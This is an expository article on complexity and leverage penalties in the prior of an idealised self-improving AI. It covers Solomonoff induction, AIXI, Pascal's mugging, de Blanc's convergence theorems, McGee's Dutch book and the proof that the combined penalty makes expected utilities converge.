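# Complexity and leverage penalties in the prior of a self-improving AI

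## What a prior does in an AI that maximises expected utility

Complexity and leverage penalties are two rules for setting an artificial agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. A complexity penalty makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its description, and a leverage penalty makes it less probable the more people's fates the agent would control if it were true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined the two in 2013, starting from a remark by the economist Robin Hanson. He wanted to fix a fault in the standard model of an ideal reasoner. Because that reasoner gives simpler hypotheses higher probability and maximises expected utility, it seems bound to obey anyone who promises it enough utility.

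### Evidence in bits

An agent moves from its prior to a posterior, its probabilities after seeing the evidence, by Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and measures evidence in bits. A likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, and a ratio of 1,024 is ten bits.

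Yudkowsky's example is a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify. Its prior probability is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 to reach roughly even odds. Watching twenty coin flips can provide evidence that strong. The exact sequence of results had a chance of one in 1,048,576 beforehand, but nobody who watched the flips and wrote them down doubts it afterwards. An agent can therefore come to believe a hypothesis with a small prior, provided that evidence of matching strength can reach it.

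Bayes' rule does not determine which prior an agent starts with. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the usual view among Bayesian philosophers, which is that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by the rule but leaves the choice of prior open. People manage without writing their priors down, but the designer of an AI has to specify one, and later evidence does not correct a bad choice. As Yudkowsky (2007) told a sceptical commenter in the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*, "agents with nonsense priors will not attain sensible posteriors".

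### Simplicity as the starting point

An idealised AI is usually given a prior that favours simple hypotheses. The simplicity of a hypothesis is measured by its description length K, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a fixed number of bits. A complexity penalty multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of description halves that probability.

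An explanation that is short in English can be long in code. "Thor did it" is a brief explanation of lightning, but a program that simulates Thor has to contain an entire mind, so it would be longer than a program that simulates Maxwell's equations.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff built a complete prior on this idea in the 1960s. In the form given by *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the universal prior of a string of bits x is

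M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. One can picture a computer that receives coin flips as its program. A particular 10-bit program turns up once in 1,024 tries and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion, so short programs account for most of what the machine prints. To predict the next bit, the agent compares how much weight lies on the programs that continue with 0 and how much on those that continue with 1. After 0101010101, the short program that repeats "01" for ever outweighs all the longer ones that print those ten digits and then do something else.

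*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) traces the design of the universal prior to two old maxims. Occam's razor is to prefer the simpler hypothesis, and Epicurus' principle is to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations. The universal prior follows both by giving simpler hypotheses more weight while giving every computable hypothesis some. Even the hypothesis that the stranger's absurd promises are true therefore keeps some positive weight.

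A proven limit on prediction loss supports this prior. Suppose a predictor loses one bit when it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. Sterkenburg sets out the proof that a weighted mixture of predictors never loses more in total than any one of its members by over log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that member's weight. With weights of 2⁻ᴷ, the excess is at most K bits. An agent in a world that runs on a 1,000-bit law therefore loses at most 1,000 bits more than if it had known the law from the start, however long it lives.

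No machine can run it, though. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the underlying argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that at each step picks a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable, and a real system could only approximate one. Sterkenburg also doubts that the prior deserves the name "universal", since it assumes that some computable process generates the world.

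On its own, Solomonoff's prior only gives predictions. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added choice with AIXI, an ideal agent that, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it, weights all computable environments by the universal prior and maximises its expected cumulative reward. Hutter's abstract, reproduced in the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), rather overstates the case in calling the theory "parameterless". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports later results showing that a bad choice of universal prior can keep AIXI from ever settling on optimal actions. The choice of prior matters more for an agent than for a predictor because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior makes some harmless act look disastrous, the agent may never try the act and so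 never learn that it is harmless.

### Expected utility, with and without a ceiling

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act a, given evidence e, is then

EU(a) = Σ P(h | e) × U(a, h)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h, P(h | e) is the posterior probability of h, and U(a, h) is the utility of what the act would bring about if h were true. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest sum.

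Much depends on how large U can get. Linear utility grows in proportion to the number of lives, or of experiences of a given quality, so the millionth life saved counts as much as the first. This has obvious moral appeal. It also means that utility has no limit, because there is no largest number of lives. A utility function is unbounded if there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. It need not be linear, since the logarithm of the number of lives grows more and more slowly but still exceeds any limit. A bounded utility function does have a limit. For instance, if saving n lives is worth n/(n + 1), no outcome is worth more than 1.

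Suppose the agent must choose between saving one life for certain and taking a one-in-a-thousand chance to save a million. If its utility is linear in n, the number of lives saved, the certain rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble 1,000, so it gambles. If its utility is n/(n + 1), the values are 0.5 and about 0.001, so it chooses the certain rescue.

### The mugger's offer

A stranger in an alley asks the agent for five dollars. Without offering any evidence, he says that the world is a computer simulation, that he comes from outside it, and that in return he will use his powers there to save 3↑↑↑3 lives.

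The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. This number has more digits than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), but a few lines of code can compute it. Naming it therefore adds only a few bits to the description of the stranger's story and barely lowers the story's prior probability.

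The rest of the story does add complexity, because a world outside this one, with its own physics and a resident who wants five-dollar bills, takes far more code to specify than the English sentence suggests. But the resulting penalty is tiny compared with the stake. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying a number of this size by that probability leaves it, for practical purposes, unchanged, so an agent with linear utility hands over the money.

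A person would laugh and walk on. Yudkowsky worried in 2007 that this reaction comes from judgement nobody had formalised, which a program would lack unless somebody put it in. An AI that computed its answer by a workable version of Solomonoff's method would have no reason to find the answer silly.

In Yudkowsky's 2007 post, a stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. Yudkowsky's 2013 essay replaces the threat with an offer to save lives, but the arithmetic is the same.

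A different version, the one best known to philosophers, is the dialogue that Bostrom (2009) published as *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal values the ten livres in it at one happy day of life and says that his utility is unbounded and linear in happy days. He puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days, compared with the one day that the money is worth to Pascal, so he hands over the wallet.

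Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to commit to a probability before he hears the size of the promise. Earlier in the conversation, he gave the mugger one chance in a thousand of paying back ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance of paying back two thousand times. He could have kept lowering the probability as the promise grew. An agent that uses the universal prior can't choose to do this, because its probabilities come from a calculation that doesn't lower them as fast as the promise grows.

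Yudkowsky later complained that a quintillion is too small to cause the problem he meant. For each stake, the table lists the description length at which a complexity penalty would reduce the expected value to about one life or one day.

| Promised stake | Bits of description needed to cancel it |
| --- | --- |
| 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) | 60 |
| 10⁸⁰ (atoms in the observable universe) | 266 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) | 332 |
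| 10 to the power of a googol (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | roughly a tower of threes one layer shorter |

Sixty bits is very little for a story about a visitor from outside the simulation, and Yudkowsky said he would happily give such a story less than one chance in 10¹⁸. Even 332 bits seems a reasonable length once the description includes the physics of the higher world and the stranger's state of mind. The defence fails for a googolplex, because the story would have to take more bits to write than there are atoms in the universe, and no one can maintain that it does. The penalty is a single exponential of the description length, so a stake of 10ⁿ needs only about 3.3n bits to cancel it when n is modest, and the stake exceeds the penalty only when it is an exponential of an exponential.

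This also means the puzzle doesn't cover decisions that affect everyone who might ever live in the reachable universe. Those decisions involve numbers nearer 10⁸⁰, which ordinary reasoning can handle on Yudkowsky's account. Numbers beyond that range can cause a worse problem than the loss of five dollars, because the sum that defines expected utility may not converge.

### From a blog post to a design question

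Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. He posted it in October 2007 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where he and Hanson both wrote, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

Hanson suggested in a brief comment that states of the world in which many people get hurt should have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky first read this as an arbitrary penalty on bad news. He saw the point when another commenter, Michael Vassar, remarked that one could prove it, because if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence. The chance of being the one who decides should therefore shrink in proportion to the number of people the decision affects.

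That thought became the leverage penalty of Yudkowsky's essay "Pascal's Muggle", posted in May 2013. The Muggle is an agent whose prior for large impacts is so low that no evidence it could receive would convince it of one. The essay combines Hanson's penalty with the complexity penalty and points out that someone will eventually have to build an actual prior into a self-improving AI. People can drop a principle when it leads to ridiculous choices, but a self-improving AI might keep the principle and reject the correction. For this reason, Yudkowsky had already argued in the 2007 discussion against fixing such faults one at a time as they come to mind.

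He called his answer recent and weak even by his own standards, and expected somebody to find flaws in it, possibly within the hour. He first described the problem as semi-open, which the essay now corrects to "wide-open". One reader had objected that even if a proposal were correct, it would still be unclear how anyone could become confident enough in it to build it into an AI. Hanson agreed with the essay's general argument, but said that he had not thought about his own suggestion very much when he made it and rather expected new scenarios to reveal problems with the solution.

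### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can change four parts of an expected-utility calculation: the prior, the updating, the utility function and the decision rule. Both penalties apply to the prior. The agent could update strictly by Bayes' rule, or it could reconsider its prior when it observes something it had thought almost impossible. The utility function could have an upper bound. The decision rule, which normally selects the act with the highest expected utility, could ignore hypotheses below some probability or select among policies, which specify what the agent does in every situation it may meet.

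Changing the prior alters what the agent believes in order to fix how it acts, a drawback that the other changes to the formula do not obviously share. One of the essay's first readers objected on this ground, writing that probabilities are supposed to be a map of the world and that badly behaved utility sums are no reason to redraw it.

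## Why a complexity penalty alone leaves the agent exploitable

A complexity penalty can cancel the stranger's promise of a googol lives but not a promise of a googolplex lives, because the second promise takes hardly any more bits to describe than the first.

Suppose the stranger's tale takes 1,000 bits when he offers to save a googol lives. Its prior probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the expected number of lives saved is 10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻³⁰¹ = 10⁻²⁰¹, and the agent keeps its five dollars. The stranger then changes "a googol" to "ten to the power of a googol". The program describing his story needs one more instruction, and 50 bits is a generous allowance for it. The prior drops to about 10⁻³¹⁶, but the number of lives grows from a 1 with a hundred zeros to a 1 with a googol zeros. Multiplying by the prior removes only about 316 of those zeros, so the expected number of lives saved is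 still enormous.

He can repeat the trick as often as he likes. If a short program computes some function f, then

K(f(n)) ≤ K(n) + c

where c depends on the program for f but not on n. Replacing n lives with f(n) lives therefore costs the story a fixed factor of about 2⁻ᶜ in probability, while the payoff grows by a factor of f(n)/n. Since f can be exponentiation, or one of Knuth's arrows, or anything else that a machine can compute, no fixed factor keeps up with it.

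The same prior works well for prediction. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky attributes this to the fact that a prediction is a probability, so each hypothesis can contribute at most its own weight. All the programs above a certain length can together shift the prediction by at most their combined weight, which shrinks towards zero as that length increases. Utilities have no such cap, so long programs can contribute more to an expected utility than short ones.

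### A series that diverges for every decision

Kaarel Hänni's unfinished note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* turns this into an explicit series. It describes a family of programs, each a complete hypothesis about the universe. Each program first replays, from a stored copy, every observation the agent has made so far. It then computes m↑↑↑m in a separate workspace, for some number m written into its code, and simulates one long, happy human life that many times.

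Only m varies from one program to the next. The stored observations and the code for the happy life take some fixed number of bits, C, and writing down m takes about log₂ m more. The prior probability of the hypothesis is therefore about

2^(−C − log₂ m) = 2^(−C) / m

With linear utility, the hypothesis contributes 2^(−C) × (m↑↑↑m)/m to the agent's expected utility. The fraction is 1 when m = 1, 2 when m = 2, and a third of 3↑↑↑3 when m = 3. The sum over all m diverges.

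The constant C doesn't solve the problem, even though it is enormous. If the agent's observations fill a gigabyte, they take 8 billion bits, and 2^(−C) is a decimal point followed by at least 2.4 billion zeros. The third term is so large that multiplying it by this factor makes no noticeable difference. The agent also can't gather evidence against the whole family, because every program in it reproduces the agent's past exactly. If tomorrow is ordinary, that refutes the programs in which the happy lives start tomorrow, but programs with one more day of stored observations take their place.

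The weight of 1/m is slightly too large, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and prior probabilities must have a finite total. The usual remedy is to require self-delimiting programs, which show the machine where to stop reading, so that no program is the beginning of another. The encoding of m must then include the length of m. A simple encoding takes about 2 log₂ m bits and gives a weight of about 1/m², and a shorter one gives roughly 1/(m (log₂ m)²). Both weights have finite sums. With a weight of 1/m², Hänni's third term becomes a ninth of 3↑↑↑3 instead of a third, and the series still diverges.

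Hänni assumes that the workspace is not part of the real universe and that repeating an identical life adds the same value every time. Both assumptions are open to challenge. Dropping the first should matter little, since computing a large number hardly makes a world better or worse. Many people would deny the second. The note's answer is a program that searches in its workspace for a universe whose utility provably exceeds some target, and then runs that universe. This requires only that arbitrarily good universes exist and that a proof can identify them. The note leaves open how to search without simulating, and so creating, many miserable universes.

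The difference in expected utility between pressing the left button and pressing the right also fails to converge, because the happy lives can depend on which one the agent presses. With a few more bits of code, one program can run the lives only if the agent presses the left button, and another only if it presses the right. If the lives arrived whatever the agent did, they would add the same amount to every act and drop out of any comparison.

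### De Blanc's two theorems

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved more general results. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) treats the world as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent picks an input, the world returns an output, and the agent's utility depends on that output. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k.

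De Blanc makes two assumptions. The first is that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and that some computable function gives a positive lower bound for each of those probabilities. The universal prior meets this condition because it gives a hypothesis a probability of at least 2^-L, where L is the length in bits of any program for it, and L is computable from the program. The second is that the absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Under both assumptions, the series for the expected utility of trying k does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

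The proof uses a function B that grows too fast for any computable function to always stay above it. In a numbered list of all programs, let B(n) be the largest output that any program up to number n produces when given k. Suppose some computable function F always stayed above B. Then one could write a program that finds its own number in the list, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) is at least as large as anything program p outputs, so B(p) ≥ F(p), which contradicts the assumption. A slight extension of this argument shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

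De Blanc then converts each program in the list into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis reproduces all the known results and, for any other input, returns the first output whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the number the program printed. Because the prior has a computable lower bound, the payoff needed to offset such a hypothesis's improbability is at most some computable function of the program's index. B exceeds that function infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the series, each a probability times a utility, therefore have an absolute value of 1 or more, so the series cannot converge.

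The proof does not depend on how fast utility grows. An agent that values the logarithm of the number of lives values a googolplex of lives at only a googol, which a complexity penalty of 332 bits will cancel. But the stranger can then name ten to the power of a googolplex lives, which the agent values at a googolplex.

The second theorem covers agents like AIXI, which repeatedly act and observe. In de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, utility depends on the agent's whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The assumptions about the prior are much the same, but the condition on utility is more delicate because no program can read an infinite sequence to the end. A program must sometimes be able to guarantee a minimum utility from a finite beginning of the sequence, and there must be no limit on how high these guarantees go. For example, utility could be the number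 of green lights the agent sees before the first red one, or zero if no red light ever comes. A program can then compute the utility exactly once the red light appears.

For a function of this kind, the expected utility of every policy is either positive infinity or undefined. If the function also lacks a lower limit in the corresponding sense, a symmetric argument shows that the expected utility is either negative infinity or undefined, so it must be undefined. The abstract mentions only this last case, which slightly overstates the result. The agent's choice of policy makes no difference because each environment in the proof ignores its actions and produces a fixed sequence of observations with a guaranteed utility.

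De Blanc assumes that utility depends on the agent's perceptions, which he calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. Such an agent is like a person who cares about the sight of his family rather than about his family. Both theorems rest on a similar assumption, so strictly speaking neither covers the stranger's offer to save people the agent will never see. Hänni's construction does cover it, because it counts lives rather than perceptions.

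A designer might find a way out by dropping one of the other assumptions. The hypothesis space could exclude some computable environments. The prior could fall so fast that it has no computable lower bound. A leverage penalty, which reduces the prior in step with the size of the payoff, can do this. Utility could also be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest fix.

The utility function could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives. This utility is unbounded, but he remarks that its expectation is finite. That seems to be true for the sample prior in his paper, which halves with each successive program in the list, but not for a prior of 2⁻ᴷ. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and most have a complexity of about n and a prior of at least about 2⁻ⁿ/n². Together they contribute at least about 1/n to the expectation.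 The sum of 1/n over all lengths is infinite, so the complexity penalty doesn't keep expected utility finite even for a utility function that grows this slowly.

### Why opposite payoffs do not cancel

A familiar answer to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and since the rewards and punishments are all infinite, they seem to cancel. Most people who hear about the mugger think of the same answer, that paying him might save 3↑↑↑3 lives or might kill 3↑↑↑3 people, and nobody can say which.

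With finite numbers, however, the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly. Let p be the probability that paying saves N people and q the probability that paying kills N people. The expected gain is (p − q) × N. Suppose N is a googolplex, p is 10⁻³⁰⁰, and q is smaller than p by one part in a trillion trillion. The difference is 10⁻³²⁴, and a googolplex times 10⁻³²⁴ is still roughly a googolplex. To bring the gain down to about one life, p and q would have to agree to roughly a googol decimal places.

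A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* defended exact cancellation by arguing that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe in the world that simulates ours. People type it anyway, because nothing connects those letters with harm rather than with benefit. Another commenter replied that the stranger's word does provide a connection, since people keep their word more often than chance. A third doubted that this applies to a being from outside the simulation, or to someone who is lying for profit.

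The third commenter may be right that the stranger's statement isn't evidence for what he says, or is even evidence against it. But the agent needs the likelihood ratio to be exactly 1, and no argument about strangers' motives can show that it is. If the ratio is slightly below 1, the agent will refuse to pay only because it expects that paying would kill 3↑↑↑3 people, so another stranger can control it by asking for the opposite of what he wants.

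Even if a designer built the prior so that every promise had an equally probable opposite, the first relevant observation would upset that symmetry. Symmetry also doesn't give the infinite series a value. For example, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … totals 0 if each 1 is paired with the −1 after it, but 1 if the first 1 is set aside and each −1 is paired with the 1 after it.

### Why large numbers are not already improbable enough

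Another quick reply is that the prior already contains something like a leverage penalty, because probabilities sum to one. If the probability of a universe with N people were at least 1/N for every large N, the total would be infinite. On this argument, the probability must therefore fall faster than 1/N.

The first step is correct, but it limits only the probabilities taken together, so a sparse set of numbers can still have far more than its share of the probability. For example, a prior could assign probability 2⁻ⁿ to a population of 3↑↑n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. The first four contributions to the expected population are 3/2, 27/4, about 950 billion, and a sixteenth of a number with 3.6 trillion digits.

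The universal prior behaves in much the same way. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than that many numbers have a description that short. Almost every number below a googolplex therefore has no description much shorter than its own digits, and the prior gives it a probability close to one in a googolplex or lower. The reply is right for these typical numbers, but the stranger doesn't name one, because pronouncing a googol random digits would take him far longer than the age of the universe. Any number he can define in a sentence or two is among the very few with short descriptions, so its complexity penalty is mild.

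Requiring the expected population of the universe to be finite would mean giving large populations even lower probabilities. But this would be an additional condition on the prior, and the universal prior doesn't meet it.

### McGee's Dutch book

The philosopher Vann McGee also argued against unbounded utility, but without appealing to complexity. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds favourable individually but that together guarantee a loss. McGee presented one in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) and concluded that a rational agent's utility must have a ceiling.

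*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes the scheme with a bookmaker who offers an endless series of bets, then tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table gives the payoffs of the first five bets in dollars, where a dollar stands for one unit of utility.

| Bet | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected value |
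| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.50 |
| 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | +0.0625 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −46 | +0.03125 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 also pays $93 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the pattern continues. Bet 1 costs a dollar if the coin never lands tails, so the agent loses even in this outcome, which has probability zero. Every bet has a positive expected value, but an agent that takes them all loses a dollar however the coin lands.

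The stakes roughly double from one bet to the next, so the scheme requires outcomes of ever greater utility. If utility were bounded above, the bookmaker would eventually be unable to offer a large enough prize. The scheme doesn't require any outcome to have infinite utility, nor does it require utility to be linear in anything.

Arntzenius and his co-authors reply that the agent is wrong to infer "all the bets are worth taking" from "each bet is worth taking". In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any number of pieces, but she will have to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. For each piece, she does better to take it than to leave it, whatever she decides about the others. Yet taking them all is a disaster. The inference fails because there is no best selection from infinitely many pieces. If there were finitely many, some selection would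 be best, and it would have to include every piece worth taking.

The same holds for the bets. Taking the first hundred is better than taking none, taking the first thousand is better still, and taking them all is worse than taking none. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a Dutch book doesn't show an agent to be irrational if it requires infinitely many bets. They also point out that the bookmaker could sell each bet to a different person. Each customer would have made a favourable bet, and the bookmaker would still gain a dollar. If he split the bets into small enough pieces, this would work even on customers with bounded utility, so Arntzenius and colleagues doubt that unbounded utility is the cause of the problem.

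Yudkowsky gives a similar reply in *Trust in Bayes*. The expected value of taking the first N bets rises with N, but the value of taking all of them is −1. If the infinite payoff is not the limit of the finite payoffs, he sees no reason why the right decision in the infinite case should be the limit of the finite decisions. He adds that bounding utility doesn't remove the problem. An agent whose utility cannot exceed $1 might trade $0.50 today for $0.75 tomorrow, then trade that for $0.875 the day after, and so on, never collecting anything.

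Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent Yudkowsky the paper, objected in the comments that the reply gives up too much. In his view, choosing by expected value makes sense because a series of choices that are each good in expectation should be good overall. He wrote that someone who drops that assumption for infinite series no longer chooses by expected utility and has accepted that a rational agent can fall for a Dutch book.

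McGee's scheme is a weak threat to a real machine, because no bookmaker can offer infinitely many bets or pay out prizes that double forever. That objection doesn't apply to de Blanc's result, because his agent faces a single decision and the infinity is in its own list of hypotheses. The two problems overlap if McGee's agent takes only the odd-numbered bets. Adding up their expected values one bet at a time gives about $1.67, but adding up the outcomes toss by toss gives +1.50, −2.50, +2.625, −2.875 and so on, which never settles. An agent with a universal prior faces the second kind of sum whenever it acts.

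### What the agent would actually do

Strictly speaking, an agent whose expected utilities are undefined isn't exploitable, because it has no preferences between acts and so doesn't prefer to pay the stranger. A more realistic agent, which stops the calculation early, does pay.

Suppose a machine considers only programs of up to 1,000 bits. It has finitely many hypotheses, so if each assigns a finite utility, every act has a definite expected utility. But a few of those programs print vastly larger numbers than the rest, and the hypotheses built on them determine what the machine does. If the limit were 1,010 bits, different hypotheses would determine it. The limit fixes the convergence problem, but the machine's behaviour is no more sensible and now depends on an arbitrary setting.

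An agent whose prior penalizes only complexity will pay whoever names the largest number. If one stranger offers 3↑↑↑3 lives for its last five dollars and another offers 3↑↑↑↑3, it pays the second. Strangers can outbid each other without money, powers or evidence, just by using notation that expresses larger numbers. One commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that word of such an agent would get around, and that anybody could then control it with a few unsupported claims.

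A rule against paying strangers would stop the mugger but leave the underlying fault, because the agent can think of the large numbers for itself. For this reason, Yudkowsky regretted in 2013 that his original post had put so much weight on the mugger. Scenarios in which the agent's slightest movement affects 3↑↑4 people would dominate its decisions, and still less probable scenarios involving 3↑↑5 people would dominate those. If it had to choose between two treatments for a disease, it would give almost no weight to which one cures more patients. It would choose the treatment favoured by some remote hypothesis about beings who care which bottle it picks up, so any benefit to the patients would be accidental.

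An agent that keeps the full infinite set of hypotheses cannot rank its acts by expected utility. Its designer could avoid the sums by using a weaker rule, under which the agent prefers one act to another if it does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. But this rule would not lead the agent to pull a child out of a pond either. The universal prior gives a positive probability to every computable world, including worlds in which saving the child sets off a catastrophe. For any two acts that lead to different observations, each does better under some hypothesis, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

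## How the leverage penalty works and when the sums converge

The leverage penalty adds a second factor to the prior. If, under a hypothesis, the agent controls the fates of N others, the penalty multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by about 1/N. The stranger in the alley then gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability of his story falls by the same factor as the stakes rise. This result is suspiciously convenient, but Hanson gives an independent reason to think that positions of such influence are that rare.

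### Why few people can control the fates of many

Suppose a world has M people, and each person's fate is controlled by one person. There are only M fates, so at most M/N people can control N fates each. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 1/N chance of being one of them. In a world of a million people, for example, at most ten can each control 100,000 fates.

Responsibility is rarely so exclusive, so *Pascal's Muggle* loosens the condition in two ways. A person counts as solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes leading to it passes through no more than ten people's decisions. A person's fate may also depend on about ten decisions of similar importance instead of one. At most 100 people then control any given fate, up to ten for each of the ten decisions, and the chance that a random person controls N fates is at most 100/N. The tens are arbitrary, and any fixed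 number c can replace the 100. Allowing 100 controllers instead of one weakens the penalty by less than seven bits, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑3.

Under this argument, it is improbable that any given inhabitant of a large world is one of the few on whom all the others depend. Somebody may still hold such a position, and the argument doesn't make large worlds themselves improbable, since a universe with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants keeps whatever probability its description length gives it.

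Yudkowsky then restates the argument in terms of nodes in a causal graph instead of people. A causal graph represents a world as a set of nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects. A node can be anything that has causes and effects, such as one step of a computation. In a finite graph, the probability that a randomly selected node is in a unique position with respect to N others is at most about 100/N, where "unique" again allows up to 100 other nodes to be in the same position.

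In a chain of 1,000 nodes where each node causes the next, the first node has 999 effects further down the chain, the second has 998, and the average is about 500. Large influence is therefore common in such a chain, but unique influence is not, because any node in between could also have changed what came later.

### Haggling with the stranger

An agent with a leverage penalty but no complexity penalty will always buy a promise to save lives if the price is low enough. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the stranger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The agent gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so it expects to save one life for its five dollars. It thinks charities working to prevent human extinction would save more lives for the same money, so it asks the stranger to save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny instead, and he agrees. The promise is now 500 times smaller, so its probability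 is 500 times higher. The agent now expects to save one life for a penny, so it pays.

The agent could also pay less. If it offered a hundredth of a penny and asked for a hundredth as many lives, it would still expect to save one. It could make the same deal with every stranger it meets, and since no hospital saves lives for a penny each, an agent that compares prices would spend all its money on these deals.

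The sum over hypotheses also fails to converge. If the agent has a 1/N chance of saving N lives, for every N from some number upwards, each hypothesis adds one expected life, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite. No prior can contain all these hypotheses, because their probabilities add up to more than 1, but we can remove most of them. Suppose that N can only be 3↑↑1, 3↑↑2, 3↑↑3, …. The probabilities are then 1/3, 1/27, about one in 7.6 trillion, …, which total less than 0.4. Each of the infinitely many remaining hypotheses still adds one expected life, so the sum is still infinite.

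### Why the combined prior converges

The essay says only that with both penalties "the whole thing should converge". The proof is short. For a hypothesis h, let K(h) be its description length and N(h) the number of others whose fates the agent would control if h were true. The combined prior satisfies

P(h) ≤ 2^(−K(h)) × c / N(h)

Suppose also that choosing act a over act b never changes utility by more than the number of fates involved:

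|U(a, h) − U(b, h)| ≤ N(h)

Multiplying the two inequalities cancels N(h), so that

Σ P(h) × |U(a, h) − U(b, h)| ≤ c × Σ 2^(−K(h)) ≤ c

The last step requires self-delimiting programs. A random sequence of bits begins with a particular K-bit program with probability 2⁻ᴷ, and it can't begin with two different self-delimiting programs, so these probabilities add up to at most one. Because the sum of the absolute values is finite, the order in which the agent adds the terms doesn't change the total.

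Under the complexity penalty alone, each program in Hänni's family contributed about 2^(−C)/m² × m↑↑↑m. The leverage penalty divides each term by m↑↑↑m, leaving 2^(−C)/m². The sum over all m is then about 1.64 × 2^(−C), and C is so large that the whole family hardly matters. The stranger also no longer gains anything by promising to save more lives. If his story takes 1,000 bits, the agent expects to save at most 100 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ lives, or about 10⁻²⁹⁹, whether he promises a thousand or 3↑↑↑3, and that is too few to be worth a penny.

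De Blanc's theorems do not rule out this convergence, because they assume a computable lower bound on the prior, and dividing by N(h) removes that bound from the combined prior. Updating on evidence does not make the sums diverge again. An observation with prior probability P(e) can raise the bound on the sum from c to at most c/P(e), which is finite but may be large enough to change what the agent does.

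### What the proof requires

Linear growth in utility is about the fastest that a penalty factor of 1/N can offset. If saving N lives were worth N², each hypothesis would contribute up to 2^(−K) × N, and the series would diverge as it did before.

The bound also applies only to the difference an act makes, not to the total value of the world. An agent that values every life equally will still expect an infinite number of lives in the universe, because the penalty lowers the probability of being in a position to control 3↑↑↑3 lives, not the probability that a universe with that many people exists. The agent must therefore first calculate the difference between the results of two acts under each hypothesis, then sum these differences over all hypotheses.

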